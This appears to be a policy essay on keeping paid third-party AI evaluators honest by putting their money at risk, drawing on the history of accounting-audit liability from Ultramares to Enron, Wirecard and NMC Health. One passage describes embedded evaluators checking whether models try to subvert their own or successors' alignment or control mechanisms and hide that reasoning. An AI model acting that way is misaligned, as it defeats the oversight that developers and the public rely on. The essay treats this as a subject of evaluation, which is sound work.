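# Putting auditors' own money at risk to keep third-party AI evaluations honest

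## Why a paid AI evaluator might go easy, and what it means to put its money at risk

In a third-party AI evaluation, an outside organisation (the evaluator, or AI auditor) tests an AI system or the safety practices of the company behind it (the developer). The evaluator might try to get a model to help with a cyberattack, probe the safeguards against misuse, or compare the developer's safety promises with what its staff actually do. It then reports to the developer, the public or both. Buyers, insurers and governments rely on these reports because they rarely have the access or the skill to run such tests themselves.

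The developer usually picks the evaluator and often pays it, so an evaluator that wants more work from that developer has a reason to go easy. Credit rating agencies and accountants who audit companies face the same problem. One old remedy is to make whoever writes a bad report lose money, for example through a lawsuit or a forfeited deposit. An auditor's exposure is the money it stands to lose if its report proves wrong or dishonest.

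### What evaluators do and who hires them

Third-party AI evaluation was a small field at the end of 2025. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates its specialist workforce at a few hundred full-time staff. METR, a nonprofit that tests what the most capable models can do on their own, had between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. Most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user, and those with more access got it under confidential contracts that each developer negotiated separately.

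Access has since widened. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to "embed" evaluators, meaning that outsiders would work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one such arrangement, in which six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control mechanisms. They will look for these signs during training, testing and internal use, and will also check whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. It is less clear how much the evaluators will see. According to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot looks much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced.

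Developers still choose their evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for the pilot. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits, said of the developers, "They kind of write their own rules" (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). Illinois has since passed a law that will require annual outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028, but for now outside evaluation is mostly voluntary.

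Money for third-party AI evaluations comes from philanthropy and from the developers. In the largest arrangement so far, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic pays for the work directly. It said in the same announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources, and that neither existed yet, as Stanciuc pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

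### The client-pays conflict

The client-pays conflict is the incentive an evaluator has to be lenient when the party it evaluates chooses and pays it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) explains that AI developers can shop around, so evaluators have an incentive to present a developer's system favourably to win the next contract. The paper compares this with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which gave top ratings to securities that did not deserve them.

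An evaluator can go easy on a developer without lying. It decides how many weeks to spend trying to draw out a dangerous capability, when to stop, and whether an ambiguous result goes in the summary or in an appendix. A reasonable expert could defend most of these choices either way. Brundage and colleagues expect the bias to be unconscious in some cases and conscious in others. They note that a rule against paying for favourable results does not remove it, because the evaluator may still believe that being hired again depends on the tone of its current report.

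Evaluators can face pressure to go easy even when developers pay them nothing. An evaluator funded entirely by donations still needs models to test, and only the developer can provide early or deep access to them. Brundage and colleagues treat this as a separate pressure, because an evaluator that writes a harsh report could lose access to the next model. Social ties are another source of pressure, and Kalkar and colleagues cite earlier work on how far evaluators and developers' staff share professional circles and ideas about which risks matter. The "future business" that an evaluator puts at risk by being severe therefore includes access and standing in a small community as well as fees, though only the fees appear in its accounts.

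### A stake in the client and a stake in being right

Independence rules are meant to remove the auditor's stake in the client. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for embedded evaluators that no frontier developer owns or governs, that have no other significant business with the developer, and that accept no payment that depends on their findings. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) also opposes payment that depends on the outcome, and cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission's rules on which financial, employment and business ties impair an accountant's independence.

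Rules can easily ban evaluators from holding shares in a developer, but repeat business is much harder to ban, and the rules mostly limit it. Brundage and colleagues report that in other fields the usual warning threshold is 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees coming from one client, but there are so few frontier developers that a specialist AI auditor might struggle to stay below it. Although rotating evaluators would weaken their ties to the developer, each new team would have to learn the developer's systems from the start. The Accenture deal shows how far practice can depart from the principle. Anthropic announced it on 18 September 2026, the same day the Forum published its letter, when Accenture was already the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

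An evaluator that owns shares in the developer gains from a favourable report whether or not the report is true. A deposit gives the evaluator a stake in being right, because it loses money if the report is false. A ban on payment contingent on findings therefore does not rule out a deposit, since forfeiture depends on whether the report is accurate, not on whether it is favourable.

That holds only if the evaluator is penalised both for missing faults and for reporting faults that aren't there. If it can lose money only by missing a fault, a harsh report is always the safe one, and it may start raising alarms it does not believe. An evaluator with a lot of money at risk can also be too lenient, if it stands to lose that money only by being critical. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an auditor that fears a lawsuit from a developer whose share price fell after a critical but honest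 report.

### Four ways to put an auditor's money at risk

The main instruments differ in who pays, what triggers the payment, who decides and how soon.

| Instrument | Who pays | Trigger | Who decides | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | The auditor, up to what it owns | Someone who suffered harm shows that a faulty report contributed to it | Usually a court, unless the parties settle | After the harm, often by years |
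| Liability insurance | The insurer, up to the policy limit; the auditor pays premiums and a deductible | A claim against the auditor that the policy covers | The insurer, or a court if the two disagree | After a claim; higher premiums follow at renewal |
| Bond | The auditor, or a guarantor that then recovers the money from the auditor | Breach of a condition that the parties wrote down in advance | Whoever the bond names, such as a regulator or arbitrator | On a finding of breach, while the bond lasts |
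| Stake and slashing | The auditor, out of a deposit locked in a blockchain system | A breach that software detects, or a successful challenge | Computer code, or a vote of other participants | Soon after the breach, before the auditor can withdraw |

Insurance and bonds can both compensate victims, since in each case a third party with money pays the claim. An insurer absorbs the loss, and the auditor pays only the deductible and any increase in next year's premium. But a guarantor that pays out on a bond normally recovers the money from the auditor. Insurance therefore makes auditors more careful only to the extent that the insurer charges careless firms more or refuses to cover them.

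An auditor is usually liable for an error only if it was also at fault. To decide that, a court compares the auditor's work with what a competent member of the profession would have done. For embedded AI evaluation, there is little to compare it with. Anthropic concedes in its announcement of the Accenture deal that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should have access to or how they should report.

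Slashing, the confiscation of part or all of a locked deposit, avoids going to court, but it needs a trigger that a machine or a quick vote can settle. *EigenAI* (2026), a design for running AI models so that outsiders can check the output, has such a trigger. The operator who runs the model locks up a stake. When someone formally disputes an output, a committee drawn from other participants repeats the computation, and each member votes on whether the result matches the operator's byte for byte. If a supermajority, for instance two-thirds, finds a mismatch, the operator loses its stake, and the challenger and the committee members each receive a share. This requires the computation to give exactly the same answer every time. Safety evaluations are not repeatable in this way. Two competent teams can probe one model for a month and disagree about how dangerous it is, so somebody has to exercise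 judgement before an evaluator forfeits anything.

The financial risk can also be much milder than in any of these cases. Kalkar and colleagues propose an oversight body that inspects evaluators' work, makes them redo unsupported conclusions at their own expense, and pauses new assignments after serious failures. An evaluator under this system would risk some weeks of staff time and a gap in its income, but not a lawsuit or the loss of a deposit.

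Many recent proposals would reduce AI evaluators' legal exposure. Speakers at a 2024 workshop, as summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), called for "safe harbors", legal protection for outsiders who test AI systems in good faith. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests similar protection for testing and reporting within an agreed scope, and a federal discussion draft of June 2026 would give licensed auditors immunity from suit except for willful misconduct. The effect of such a rule depends on whose lawsuits it stops. Preventing developers from suing over unwelcome findings removes a reason for evaluators to go easy, but if the rule also blocks suits by people who relied on a careless clean report, it removes a reason to be careful. Brundage and colleagues therefore want safe harbors to be narrow and conditional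 on good practice, and warn against a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor answers for the harm.

### How much would have to be at risk

A small model gives a sense of the sums. Suppose an evaluator can do a quick job or a careful one, and that it cares only about money. Five quantities matter:

- b, the chance that the system has a serious fault;
- Δq, the gain in the chance of finding that fault if the evaluator works carefully;
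- d, the chance that a missed fault later comes to light and someone traces it to the evaluator;
- L, what the evaluator then loses;
- c, the extra cost of careful work.

Care changes the outcome only when there is a fault and the quick job would have missed it, which happens with probability b × Δq. A miss costs the evaluator something only with probability d, and the cost is then L. On average, then, careful work saves b × Δq × d × L, and it pays when

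b × Δq × d × L ≥ c.

These numbers are illustrative and do not come from data on AI audits. Suppose one system in ten has a serious fault (b = 10%), care raises the chance of finding it from 40% to 90% (Δq = 50 percentage points), and d is 30%. Suppose also that careful work costs an extra $300,000, which is the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a whole basic audit. Care then prevents a miss in one engagement out of 20 and a penalty in about one out of 67. L must be at least $20 million for the avoided penalties to cover the extra $300,000.

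The answer depends heavily on d. If only 3% of missed faults are traced to the evaluator, L must reach $200 million. There are good reasons to think d could be low in AI. Developers change their systems constantly, and an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so an evaluator can often reply that the fault was not there when it looked. Harm may also have several causes, contracts are confidential, and published reports often leave out the method. A tenfold rise in the chance of being caught deters exactly as much as a tenfold rise in the penalty. Re-performance, in which a second team repeats the first team's tests, therefore matters a great deal to any scheme of this kind. Brundage and colleagues mention it as one way for an oversight body to inspect auditors.

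Careful work is no use if the evaluator then sits on what it found. Once it knows of a fault, b and Δq drop out. Silence costs d × L on average, while speaking up costs F, the future business it would lose. Reporting pays when

d × L ≥ F.

If F is $3 million and d is 30%, L must be at least $10 million for reporting a known fault to be worthwhile. If L is $15 million, the evaluator would report any fault it stumbled on but would not find it worthwhile to look hard. The $20 million figure for a careful search leaves out lost business. An evaluator that finds and reports a fault also loses F, so its gain from finding the fault is d × L − F. With F at $3 million, L has to rise to $30 million before a careful search followed by an honest report beats a quick job.

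The model leaves out reputation, which can act as an addition to L if other clients leave an evaluator after a public failure. Whether they leave depends on who they are. Insurers and buyers want accuracy, while a developer looking for an easy audit may not mind a record of missed faults. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026), which analyzes blockchain networks that supply services such as data storage, separates cases where a deposit is enough from cases where the necessary deposit is infeasibly large and reputation has to deter cheating instead. Deposits are enough where cryptographic proof exposes nearly all cheating. AI evaluation looks closer to the cases that depend on reputation.

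### When the auditor cannot pay

L has a ceiling, because an evaluator cannot lose more than it owns. The economist Steven Shavell named this "the judgment proof problem" in a 1986 article. Raising damages above what a party owns does not make it more careful, because it would lose the same amount either way. For an evaluator with $5 million in assets and d = 30%, hiding a known fault costs at most $1.5 million on average, however much a court awards. That is well below the $3 million in business it would lose by reporting the fault.

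Some evaluators have more than that. METR said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. A $20 million penalty would take more than a quarter of this sum, which donors gave for research and not as a reserve against claims, and a $200 million penalty would far exceed it. Accenture could pay such amounts, but a large firm with a large contract also has more to lose by offending its client. If, hypothetically, $100 million of revenue depended on Anthropic's goodwill, honest reporting at d = 30% would need an exposure of about $333 million. Moving the work to a richer firm raises the maximum L but may well raise F too.

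### Refusal, narrow scoping and collusion

An auditor that faces a large L can turn the work down instead of working harder. Suppose that 1% of sound systems bring a wrongful $20 million penalty, because a court or a panel blames the evaluator for harm that it could not have foreseen. Nine systems in ten are sound, so the expected cost is 90% × 1% × $20 million, or $180,000 per engagement, and more care does not reduce it. Careful work also misses one serious fault in ten, which adds another $60,000. Unless fees cover all these costs, it makes sense for the auditor to decline risky clients, withhold reports or leave the market. If the penalty has to be $200 million because detection is poor, the same 1% error rate costs $1.8 million per engagement, six times the cost of the careful work.

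Auditors are unlikely to refuse all systems at the same rate. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors, who have far less capital than developers or insurers, will decline the highest-risk systems, where an outside check is most valuable. The firms most willing to stay may be those with nothing to lose, which the penalty does not deter. So the first question about any industry that has put auditors' money at risk is whether auditors left, and which ones.

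Other auditors keep the client but scope the audit narrowly, limiting what they test or conclude so that little can later prove wrong. One of Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusions for a basic audit is that a three-week test through a programming interface found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Almost nothing that happened afterwards could falsify that. Such limits are often honest. Kalkar and colleagues want every finding tied to a specific version and use, and they want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid result, partly so that a developer cannot get a clean report by withholding information. A limit is defensive rather than honest if the auditor dropped the tests most likely to find something. Outsiders have difficulty seeing this, so there is some value in a right like the one Apollo Research obtained from OpenAI, to explain publicly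 the conditions and limits of its work.

Auditors may also collude with a client or with each other to give or protect a false result. Any scheme that relies on auditors checking one another is vulnerable to this, especially in a profession of a few hundred people, where an auditor may later need the same favour from a colleague. *EigenAI* tries to discourage collusion with lightweight random re-checks, which carry no penalty themselves but mean that an inspection is always possible.

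Exposure can itself create a motive for collusion once the report is out. Before publication, the threat of losing L gives the auditor a reason to search for errors. Afterwards, the auditor loses money if an error it missed comes to light, so it has a reason to keep the error hidden. Evaluators will often face this situation if verification continues after release and covers each new version, as Kalkar and colleagues recommend, because a team that returns to a system is well placed to discover what it missed the first time. With L at $20 million and d at 30%, staying silent costs the auditor $6 million on average, while admitting the error costs the full $20 million plus the $3 million of business. The developer will usually prefer silence too, because it has been selling the system on the strength of the clean report. For correction to pay on these numbers, the penalty for an error that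 the auditor reports itself could be no more than $3 million.

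## Auditors of company accounts: a century of lawsuits

Most large companies must have an outside accounting firm examine their annual accounts. The auditor tests a sample of the records, questions managers, confirms some balances with banks and customers, and gives an opinion on whether the accounts present a fair picture. Investors and lenders rely on that opinion, but the company pays for it and usually has a large say in choosing the auditor. These auditors therefore face the same client-pays conflict as AI evaluators. Over about a century, courts and legislatures have changed how much money auditors stand to lose, which has allowed researchers to compare audits done when auditors had more or less money at risk.

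### Who may sue a careless auditor

In 1924 the New York firm Touche, Niven & Company certified a balance sheet showing that the rubber importer Fred Stern & Company had a net worth of more than $1 million. Stern was insolvent, and its books included about $700,000 in customer debts that did not exist. Touche supplied 32 numbered copies of its certificate and knew that Stern would show them to lenders, but did not know which lenders. Ultramares Corporation lent Stern money, lost it when Stern went bankrupt, and sued Touche for negligence and later for fraud.

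In *Ultramares Corporation v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court rejected the negligence claim. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo worried that a single slip could expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". EBSCO's *Ultramares Case Establishes Liability for Auditors* explains that, under the ruling, an auditor that made an honest mistake was liable only to the client that had hired it. The ruling overturned a jury award that EBSCO puts at $187,576. Ultramares could still pursue its fraud claim, and Cardozo allowed that very gross negligence might be evidence that an auditor never believed its own opinion.

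Under this rule, only the audited company can sue over a careless audit, and it is the party least likely to complain about a lenient one. Managers rarely sue an auditor for failing to catch their misconduct. Most claims come after the company collapses, when an administrator or trustee takes over and sues in its name. Some American courts later let more people sue. New Jersey's supreme court went furthest in 1983, when it extended the auditor's duty to anyone who could foreseeably rely on the accounts for a proper business purpose. The state's legislature reversed this in 1995.

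Congress had already set much stricter rules for the sale of new securities. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 (*Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*) covers the document that a company files before selling securities to the public. If the document contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact, anyone who bought the securities without knowing this can sue those responsible, including the accountants who certified the figures. Credit rating agencies were long exempt. Buyers normally don't have to show that they read the accounts or that the auditor was careless. Instead, the auditor must prove that it investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe the figures (the due-diligence defence).

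The accounting firm Peat, Marwick, Mitchell tried that defence in 1968, after investors lost money on BarChris, a builder of bowling alleys. It failed because the senior accountant had spent only about 20 hours on the final review before the sale and had accepted management's answers without checking them. A separate law, the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, covers shares that already trade, and it makes auditors much harder to hold liable. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that investors suing under its main anti-fraud provision must prove an intent to deceive. Lower courts have accepted recklessness instead, but ordinary carelessness is not enough.

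In Britain the House of Lords came close to Cardozo's position in *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990). Caparo had bought shares in Fidelity, a maker of electrical goods, and then taken the company over. It alleged that Fidelity's audited accounts had reported a profit when the company had made a loss. The judges held that the law requires an audit so that shareholders as a body can supervise the directors, not to help anyone decide whether to buy shares. The auditor therefore owed Caparo no duty of care, either as an outside investor or as an existing shareholder buying more. If a hospital bought an AI system because of an evaluator's report and later sued the evaluator, the outcome might likewise depend on whom the report was for rather than on how careful the work was.

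### Limits on what auditors can lose

For most of the 20th century, audit firms were general partnerships, so partners risked their homes and savings on one another's work. Laventhol & Horwath, then the seventh-largest accounting firm in the United States, filed for bankruptcy in November 1990 while facing more than 100 lawsuits. Its partners, including many who had never worked on the disputed audits, had to contribute tens of millions of dollars towards its debts. The six largest firms said lawsuits had cost them $477 million in 1991, or about 9% of their American audit and accounting revenue, and campaigned for relief.

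Part of that relief came from a new legal form, the limited liability partnership, which Texas introduced in 1991. Partners in such a firm generally stay liable for their own misconduct, but creditors cannot take their personal assets because of a colleague's mistake. The firm can still lose everything it owns. The six largest American firms had all converted by the end of 1994, and Britain allowed the same form from 2001. The change also gave partners less reason to watch one another.

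Congress then changed how courts divide damages, through the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. Until then, an auditor that shared responsibility for a fraud could end up paying all the damages if the managers were bankrupt. The act made most auditors sued under the 1934 law liable only for their own share. Suppose investors lose $100 million, a jury finds the auditor 10% responsible, and nobody else can pay. The auditor could have owed the full $100 million under the old rule, but under the new one it would owe $10 million, plus at most another $5 million towards what the others cannot pay, with an exception that protects small investors who lost a large part of their wealth. An auditor is still liable for the whole loss if it knowingly took part in the fraud or loses a Section 11 case.

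Several European countries instead cap the amount. Until 2021, German law limited damages to €4 million per audit for a listed company and €1 million for most others. Gibson Dunn's *Consequences of Wirecard Scandal* explains that the cap applied even to gross negligence, and that the company could recover more only if the auditor had acted with intent. The payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020, after its auditor, EY, refused to approve accounts that included about €1.9 billion in cash that nobody could find. Germany then raised the cap for listed companies to €16 million and removed it for gross negligence. The limit became €4 million for unlisted banks and insurers and €1.5 million for other companies, according to Baker McKenzie's *The impact of the FISG for auditors in Germany* (2021). The reform largely did not change who can sue. As a rule, only the audited company can bring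 such a claim, not its shareholders, according to Glass Lewis' *Wirecard Accounting Scandal Prompts Germany to Act on Financial Market Integrity*.

Under the first section's model, the old €4 million cap was a weak deterrent. An auditor with a 30% chance of being found out would lose €1.2 million on average by staying silent about a known error. If it expected to lose more than that in future fees by speaking up, it had no financial reason to do so. The new cap raises the average loss from staying silent to €4.8 million.

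German experts disagreed about the change. The accounting professor Hansrudi Lenz told parliament that higher liability limits, and no limit for gross negligence, would give auditors an effective incentive to be careful. The German auditors' institute, the IDW, replied that nobody could insure unlimited liability and that the threat of it would put young people off the profession. Baker McKenzie expected insurers to hesitate or raise premiums sharply, and doubted that the reform would prevent another scandal.

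Austria's cap on auditors' liability rises with the size of the company, up to €12 million for the largest. The statute, as reproduced by JUSLINE, does not protect an auditor that knew it was not independent or was grossly negligent in failing to realise it. A similar rule could limit what AI evaluators pay for honest errors while keeping conflicts of interest expensive.

### Do auditors work harder when they can lose more?

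When a company goes public, its auditor works under two liability regimes in turn. Section 11 covers the accounts in the offering document, while the more lenient 1934 law governs most claims over later accounts. *Litigation Risk, Audit Quality, and Audit Fees* (Venkataraman, Weber and Willenborg, 2008) compares audits under the two regimes in a sample of American companies that had gone public. It looks at accruals, which are accounting entries for income and costs that have not yet turned into cash, such as sales for which customers still owe money. Managers who want to inflate profits often do so through accruals. Accruals were lower in the accounts covered by Section 11 than in the later ones, and auditors charged more for the Section 11 audits. This is consistent with the idea that auditors who face a larger loss do more work and give managers less room to inflate profits.

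The comparison is imperfect because other things also change when a company goes public. Underwriters, their lawyers and the Securities and Exchange Commission all examine the accounts before the sale, and they might restrain managers even if auditors did nothing different. Higher fees also don't prove that auditors worked longer hours, since part of the increase may pay them for the extra risk.

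Evidence from the 1995 reform supports the same conclusion. *Bankruptcies, Audit Reports, and the Reform Act* (Geiger and Raghunandan, 2001) examined American companies that went bankrupt and found that auditors were less likely after the reform than before it to have warned in their last report that the company might not survive. Such a warning can anger a client and hasten its collapse, so it is a good test of whether an auditor will deliver bad news. But the new law applied to every auditor at once, so it is hard to rule out that the booming economy of the late 1990s contributed more to the change than the law did.

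Protecting partners' personal assets seems to have mattered less. In *The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets from the threat of liability*, Lennox and Li (2012) studied British audit firms that switched from unlimited to limited liability. If partners had been careful mainly because they feared personal ruin, their audits should have become worse after the switch. They found no sign of this. One likely reason is that partners still had plenty to lose, including the firm's capital, its reputation and their own future income. Claims large enough to exhaust all of that were rare, so partners may hardly have thought about losing their houses when deciding how hard to press a client.

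These studies suggest that auditors respond to who can sue them and what the plaintiff must prove, and much less to a catastrophic loss that almost never happens. This is useful for designing an AI evaluator's financial exposure, since an evaluator with modest assets could still face a moderate loss with a fairly high probability. The studies use accruals and bankruptcy warnings as stand-ins for audit quality, which none of them measures directly because most audit errors never come to light.

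### Dropping the risky clients

Laux and Newman (2010), in *Auditor Liability and Client Acceptance Decisions*, built a mathematical model of an auditor that can turn a client away. They found a U-shaped relationship, with refusals of risky clients most common when liability is either very weak or very strict. When liability is very strict, expected damages and legal costs exceed any fee the client could pay, as the first section explained. When it is very weak, the auditor has little reason to work hard, so its report may be worth too little to investors for a risky company to find an audit worth paying for. The model doesn't show what level of liability would minimize refusals in any real market, but it suggests that removing liability entirely is not the way to get risky clients audited.

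Auditors do drop clients that could get them sued. Shu (2000), in *Auditor resignations*, found that American auditors were more likely to resign from a client when the client's legal risk had risen. Johnstone and Bedard (2004), in *Audit Firm Portfolio Management Decisions*, used private data from one large firm on the clients it accepted, kept and dropped. The clients it dropped were riskier than those it kept, and its new clients were safer than its existing ones.

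The risky companies still needed an audit. Raghunandan and Rama (1999), in *Auditor Resignations and the Market for Audit Services*, found that companies whose auditor had resigned were less likely to hire one of the largest firms next than companies that had dismissed their auditor. Smaller firms tend to have less money to lose and less experience of complex accounts. Liability can therefore improve the average audit at a large firm while sending the riskiest companies to the auditors it deters least. American listed companies must at least disclose an auditor's resignation, which gives outsiders a signal, whereas an AI evaluator can decline a contract without outsiders ever learning of it.

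### Future fees as a bond

Even without lawsuits, an audit firm can lose other clients over a bad audit. The economist Linda DeAngelo argued in *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981) that this makes large firms more trustworthy than small ones. An auditor that already knows a company's systems can do next year's audit more cheaply than a newcomer, and switching auditors is a nuisance for the company, so the auditor can expect future profit from each existing client. If the public learns that the auditor went easy on one client, others may leave, and the auditor loses the profit it expected from them. That future profit acts like a bond, and the more clients a firm has, the larger the bond is compared with what any one client can offer for a favourable report.

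A firm's size does not help if most of its profit comes from a single client. Let w be the share of the auditor's future profit that comes from the client under audit, d the chance that a hidden error comes to light, and s the share of the remaining business that would then leave. Reporting the error costs w. Hiding it costs, on average, d × s × (1 − w). Honesty pays when

d × s × (1 − w) ≥ w.

With d at 30% and half the other business leaving, this holds only if the client accounts for no more than about 13% of the auditor's future profit. That is close to the usual warning threshold of 10% or 15% of fees. If no other clients would leave, s is zero and there is no bond at any size.

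A client that provides 1% of a global firm's revenue may provide a third of one office's work and nearly all of one partner's. *Does size matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2001) found no evidence that American offices of the five largest audit firms were more lenient towards the clients they depended on most. If anything, they were stricter, which suggests that they feared the damage a large client's failure could do to them. This is good evidence for DeAngelo's argument in ordinary cases, but the data predate the collapse of Arthur Andersen.

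### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen was one of those five firms, with 85,000 staff and annual revenue of about $9 billion. In 2000 the energy trader Enron paid it $52 million, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. That was well under 1% of the firm's revenue, so by DeAngelo's reasoning Andersen had every reason to be strict with Enron. But David Duncan, the lead partner on the account, worked mainly on Enron, and his standing in the Houston office depended on keeping the client happy.

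Andersen's senior partners knew that Enron was a risky client. In February 2001 they met to decide whether to keep it, and discussed its aggressive accounting and its heavy use of outside partnerships to book profits and keep debts off its balance sheet. According to an internal email about the meeting, they also thought that fees could reach $100 million a year. They decided to keep Enron as a client. A few weeks later, after Enron complained about Carl Bass, an in-house accounting specialist who had objected to some of Enron's methods, Andersen removed him from advising on the account.

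The firm had already agreed in 2001 to pay $110 million to shareholders of Sunbeam, an appliance maker, and a $7 million penalty over its audits of Waste Management, a rubbish-collection company. The Waste Management case also left it under a court order not to break the securities laws again, so another scandal could be far more expensive than the last.

On 12 October 2001 an Andersen lawyer reminded the Houston team of the firm's policy on discarding documents. Enron then announced a large quarterly loss and a $1.2 billion reduction in shareholders' equity, and federal regulators began asking questions. On 23 October Duncan told the team to follow the policy. Staff shredded paper and deleted emails on a large scale until 9 November, the day after the Securities and Exchange Commission served a subpoena. By then, exposure to liability gave the people involved a reason to destroy the evidence.

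Prosecutors charged Andersen as a firm with obstruction of justice in March 2002, and a jury convicted it in June. Clients had begun leaving months earlier. The firm gave up auditing public companies at the end of August, and almost all of its 28,000 American employees lost their jobs or moved elsewhere, though few had worked on the Enron account. In 2005, when the firm no longer had an audit practice, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge had not told the jury that it could convict only if the firm knew it was doing wrong.

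Andersen lost far more than any court would have ordered it to pay, but the prospect of such a loss had not deterred it. The size of a penalty matters less if the people making the decision do not expect it or will not bear most of it themselves. Duncan risked his career if he lost the Enron account, while the harm from a scandal would fall mostly on thousands of colleagues. The firm's destruction also did little for Enron's investors. They recovered about $7.2 billion, almost all of it from banks that had financed the company, while Andersen's American firm contributed $72.5 million.

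Researchers have also used the case to test whether an auditor's reputation has a market value. Chaney and Philipich (2002), in *Shredded Reputation*, found that the share prices of Andersen's other clients fell in the days after it admitted destroying documents, which suggested that investors doubted those accounts too. Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008) questioned this in *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal*, because Andersen had many clients in the energy business and bad news for that industry on the same days could explain much of the fall. Still, clients did leave in large numbers, so the bond that DeAngelo described was real, although it took a spectacular failure to trigger it and the firm then lost all of it at once.

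### Wording that leaves little to sue over

In its 1924 certificate, Touche told readers that Stern's balance sheet agreed with the company's books and, in its opinion, gave "a true and correct view" of Stern's finances. The first claim got Touche into trouble because Cardozo treated it as a statement of fact, and a jury could have found that the firm had made it without checking. American accountants soon stopped using the word "certify", and in the 1930s they adopted a standard report that presented the whole conclusion as an opinion.

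Modern clean audit reports follow a similar template for nearly every company. The auditor gives its opinion that the accounts are fair "in all material respects" under a named set of accounting rules, and adds that an audit offers reasonable but not absolute assurance. To prove that such a report was careless, a plaintiff usually has to show that the auditor broke professional standards, which the profession itself wrote for many years. The template makes reports easy to compare and stops auditors from hiding bad news in vague language, but it also means that auditors rarely volunteer anything specific enough to be wrong. For example, an auditor with strong views on whether a company's profits are likely to last has no reason to share them in the standard report.

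British auditors go further and state to whom they accept no responsibility. In 2002 a Scottish judge refused to throw out a claim by the Royal Bank of Scotland against the auditor of one of its clients, because the auditor knew that the bank would see the accounts and had not disclaimed responsibility to it. The English accountants' institute responded by drafting a paragraph for its members' reports, which says that the auditor accepts no responsibility to anyone except the company and its shareholders as a body. In 2015 such a disclaimer was the main reason the High Court threw out a claim by Barclays against the firm Grant Thornton over loans to a hotel group.

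AI evaluators could follow the same path. If lawmakers let anyone who relied on a report sue, a sensible evaluator would add a disclaimer and move towards standard wording for its conclusions. To prevent this, lawmakers would have to make such disclaimers unenforceable, as Section 11 in effect does, or specify in advance which questions a report must answer.

### Too few firms to punish

Eight firms dominated the auditing of large companies in the 1980s. Mergers reduced them to five, and the fall of Andersen left four: Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. A large multinational often cannot hire some of them, because one may already be its consultant and another may audit its main competitor. If it drops its auditor after a scandal, it may have only one or two alternatives, and those firms have probably had scandals too. The share of clients that would leave, s in the formula above, falls as the number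 of firms shrinks.

Authorities also hesitate to impose penalties that could destroy a large audit firm. In 2005 American prosecutors had evidence that KPMG had sold illegal tax shelters, and the firm admitted it. An indictment might have destroyed KPMG, as one had destroyed Andersen, and left only three large audit firms. The prosecutors settled for $456 million and a period of outside monitoring. In 2008 the European Commission recommended that member countries limit auditors' liability, partly because it feared that one very large claim could bring down another big firm. Even a large penalty is a weak deterrent if authorities are afraid to impose it. Only a handful of organisations can test the most advanced AI models, so a regulator could soon be in the same position. Smaller penalties that it can impose repeatedly would be more credible.

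### NMC Health and Wirecard

Two cases against EY show how this body of law works today. NMC Health, a hospital operator based in Abu Dhabi, was once worth £8.6 billion on the London Stock Exchange. In December 2019 the investment firm Muddy Waters, which stood to profit if NMC's share price fell, published a report accusing it of inflating its earnings and hiding its debts. NMC collapsed four months later with about $4 billion of debt missing from its published accounts. EY had audited NMC from 2012 to 2018.

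The administrators who took over NMC sued EY for negligence in 2022, seeking more than £2 billion. Most cases of this sort settle early, but this one went through a 15-week trial in London that began in May 2025. According to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Watchdog Slammed EY's NMC Audit in Early Report, Lawyers Say* (2025), the administrators' lawyers told the court that Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, had provisionally found "a complete lack of professional skepticism" in EY's audit for 2018. EY denied the whole claim. City AM's *EY coughs up over £100m to settle NMC Health court conflict* reports that the two sides settled in February 2026, before the judge had ruled, with no admission of liability. NMC received £105.5 million, about 5% of the sum it had sought.

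Much of that money never reached NMC's creditors. An outside investor had paid for the lawsuit in return for a share of the proceeds. Bubb Humfryes (2026), in *NMC Health v EY*, lists about £48 million to repay this funding, £22 million as the investor's return, and roughly £6.45 million in further legal fees after the settlement. That leaves about £29 million before any other costs. Bubb Humfryes, who sympathises with the auditors, calls the outcome a solid result for EY and thinks it suggests the firm's defence had merit.

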